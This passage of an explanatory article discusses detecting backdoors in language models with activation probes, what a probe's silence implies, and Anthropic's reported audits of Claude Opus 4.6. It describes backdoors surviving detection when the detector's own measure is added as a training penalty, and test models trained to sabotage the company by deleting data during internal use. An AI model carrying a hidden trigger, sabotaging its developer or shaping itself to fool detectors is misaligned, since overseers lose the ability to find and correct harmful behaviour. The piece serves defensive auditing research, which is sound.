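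Anthropic's clean Claude 2 control can't show how the yes/no probe's scores vary among clean models with different learning rates, data or safety training. A developer using an activation detector should include clean models that differ in these ways in the comparison set. After retraining a model, they should also set the detector's threshold again, because the activations may have changed.

A correct alarm may also point to a backdoor that no longer works. In one of Khilar's models, further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, yet the detector still ranked the backdoor's trigger first in the vocabulary. A developer would want to know that the model had been poisoned, but the alarm didn't show that it was still dangerous.

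### What silence means

Like output testing, an audit with a probe can miss a backdoor if the trigger doesn't appear in the test prompts. If the trigger turns up in one ordinary prompt in a million, even a perfect probe will probably raise no alarm over 100,000 prompts. After such a result, an auditor who initially put the chance of such a backdoor at 5% should lower that estimate only to about 4.5%.

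Silence is slightly more informative during deployment, since an attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. But the developer doesn't know whether anyone has tried. Repeated attacks don't necessarily make detection more likely. If misses were independent, a detector with 90% recall would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three attacks in a row. But if the probe's direction doesn't fit the backdoor, it may miss all of them.

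Detectors that examine the model without running it don't need the trigger, so when they raise no alarm, that can be stronger evidence that the model has no backdoor. The evidence is weaker if whoever planted the backdoor knew the method. When Khilar added the detector's own measure to the training objective as a penalty, the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, but the method no longer identified the trigger in any of the eight models. The trigger still ranked first in some part of the network in all eight, but the rule for combining the parts failed to pick it out.

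### What Anthropic reports about its own checks

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with three kinds of activation-based interpretability tool in its alignment assessment, according to the model's system card. These were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations; attribution graphs, which trace which internal features contributed to an output; and sparse-autoencoder features.

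The company's risk report from the same month describes several person-weeks of open-ended investigation by interpretability researchers. Anthropic thinks this work would probably, though not certainly, have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It doesn't think the work would be likely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied, as a backdoor is without its trigger. It expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch" and knows of no way to rule out harmful behaviour in situations it hasn't tested.

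Anthropic has also tested its auditing on models with known faults. In one exercise, it trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, mainly when they were used internally. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three and didn't flag either of two benign models. This is encouraging because the sabotage depended on context. However, nobody had trained the models to hide it, and Anthropic's auditors would think to test internal use. In an earlier exercise, human investigators also found the problem in a Claude Haiku 3.5 model that the company had worked hard to make difficult to audit. The risk report doesn't describe either exercise as a test of a secret trigger.

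Anthropic assumes that Claude Opus 4.6 may have rare, context-dependent misbehaviour that remains undiscovered, and relies partly on monitoring and security measures to limit any resulting harm.
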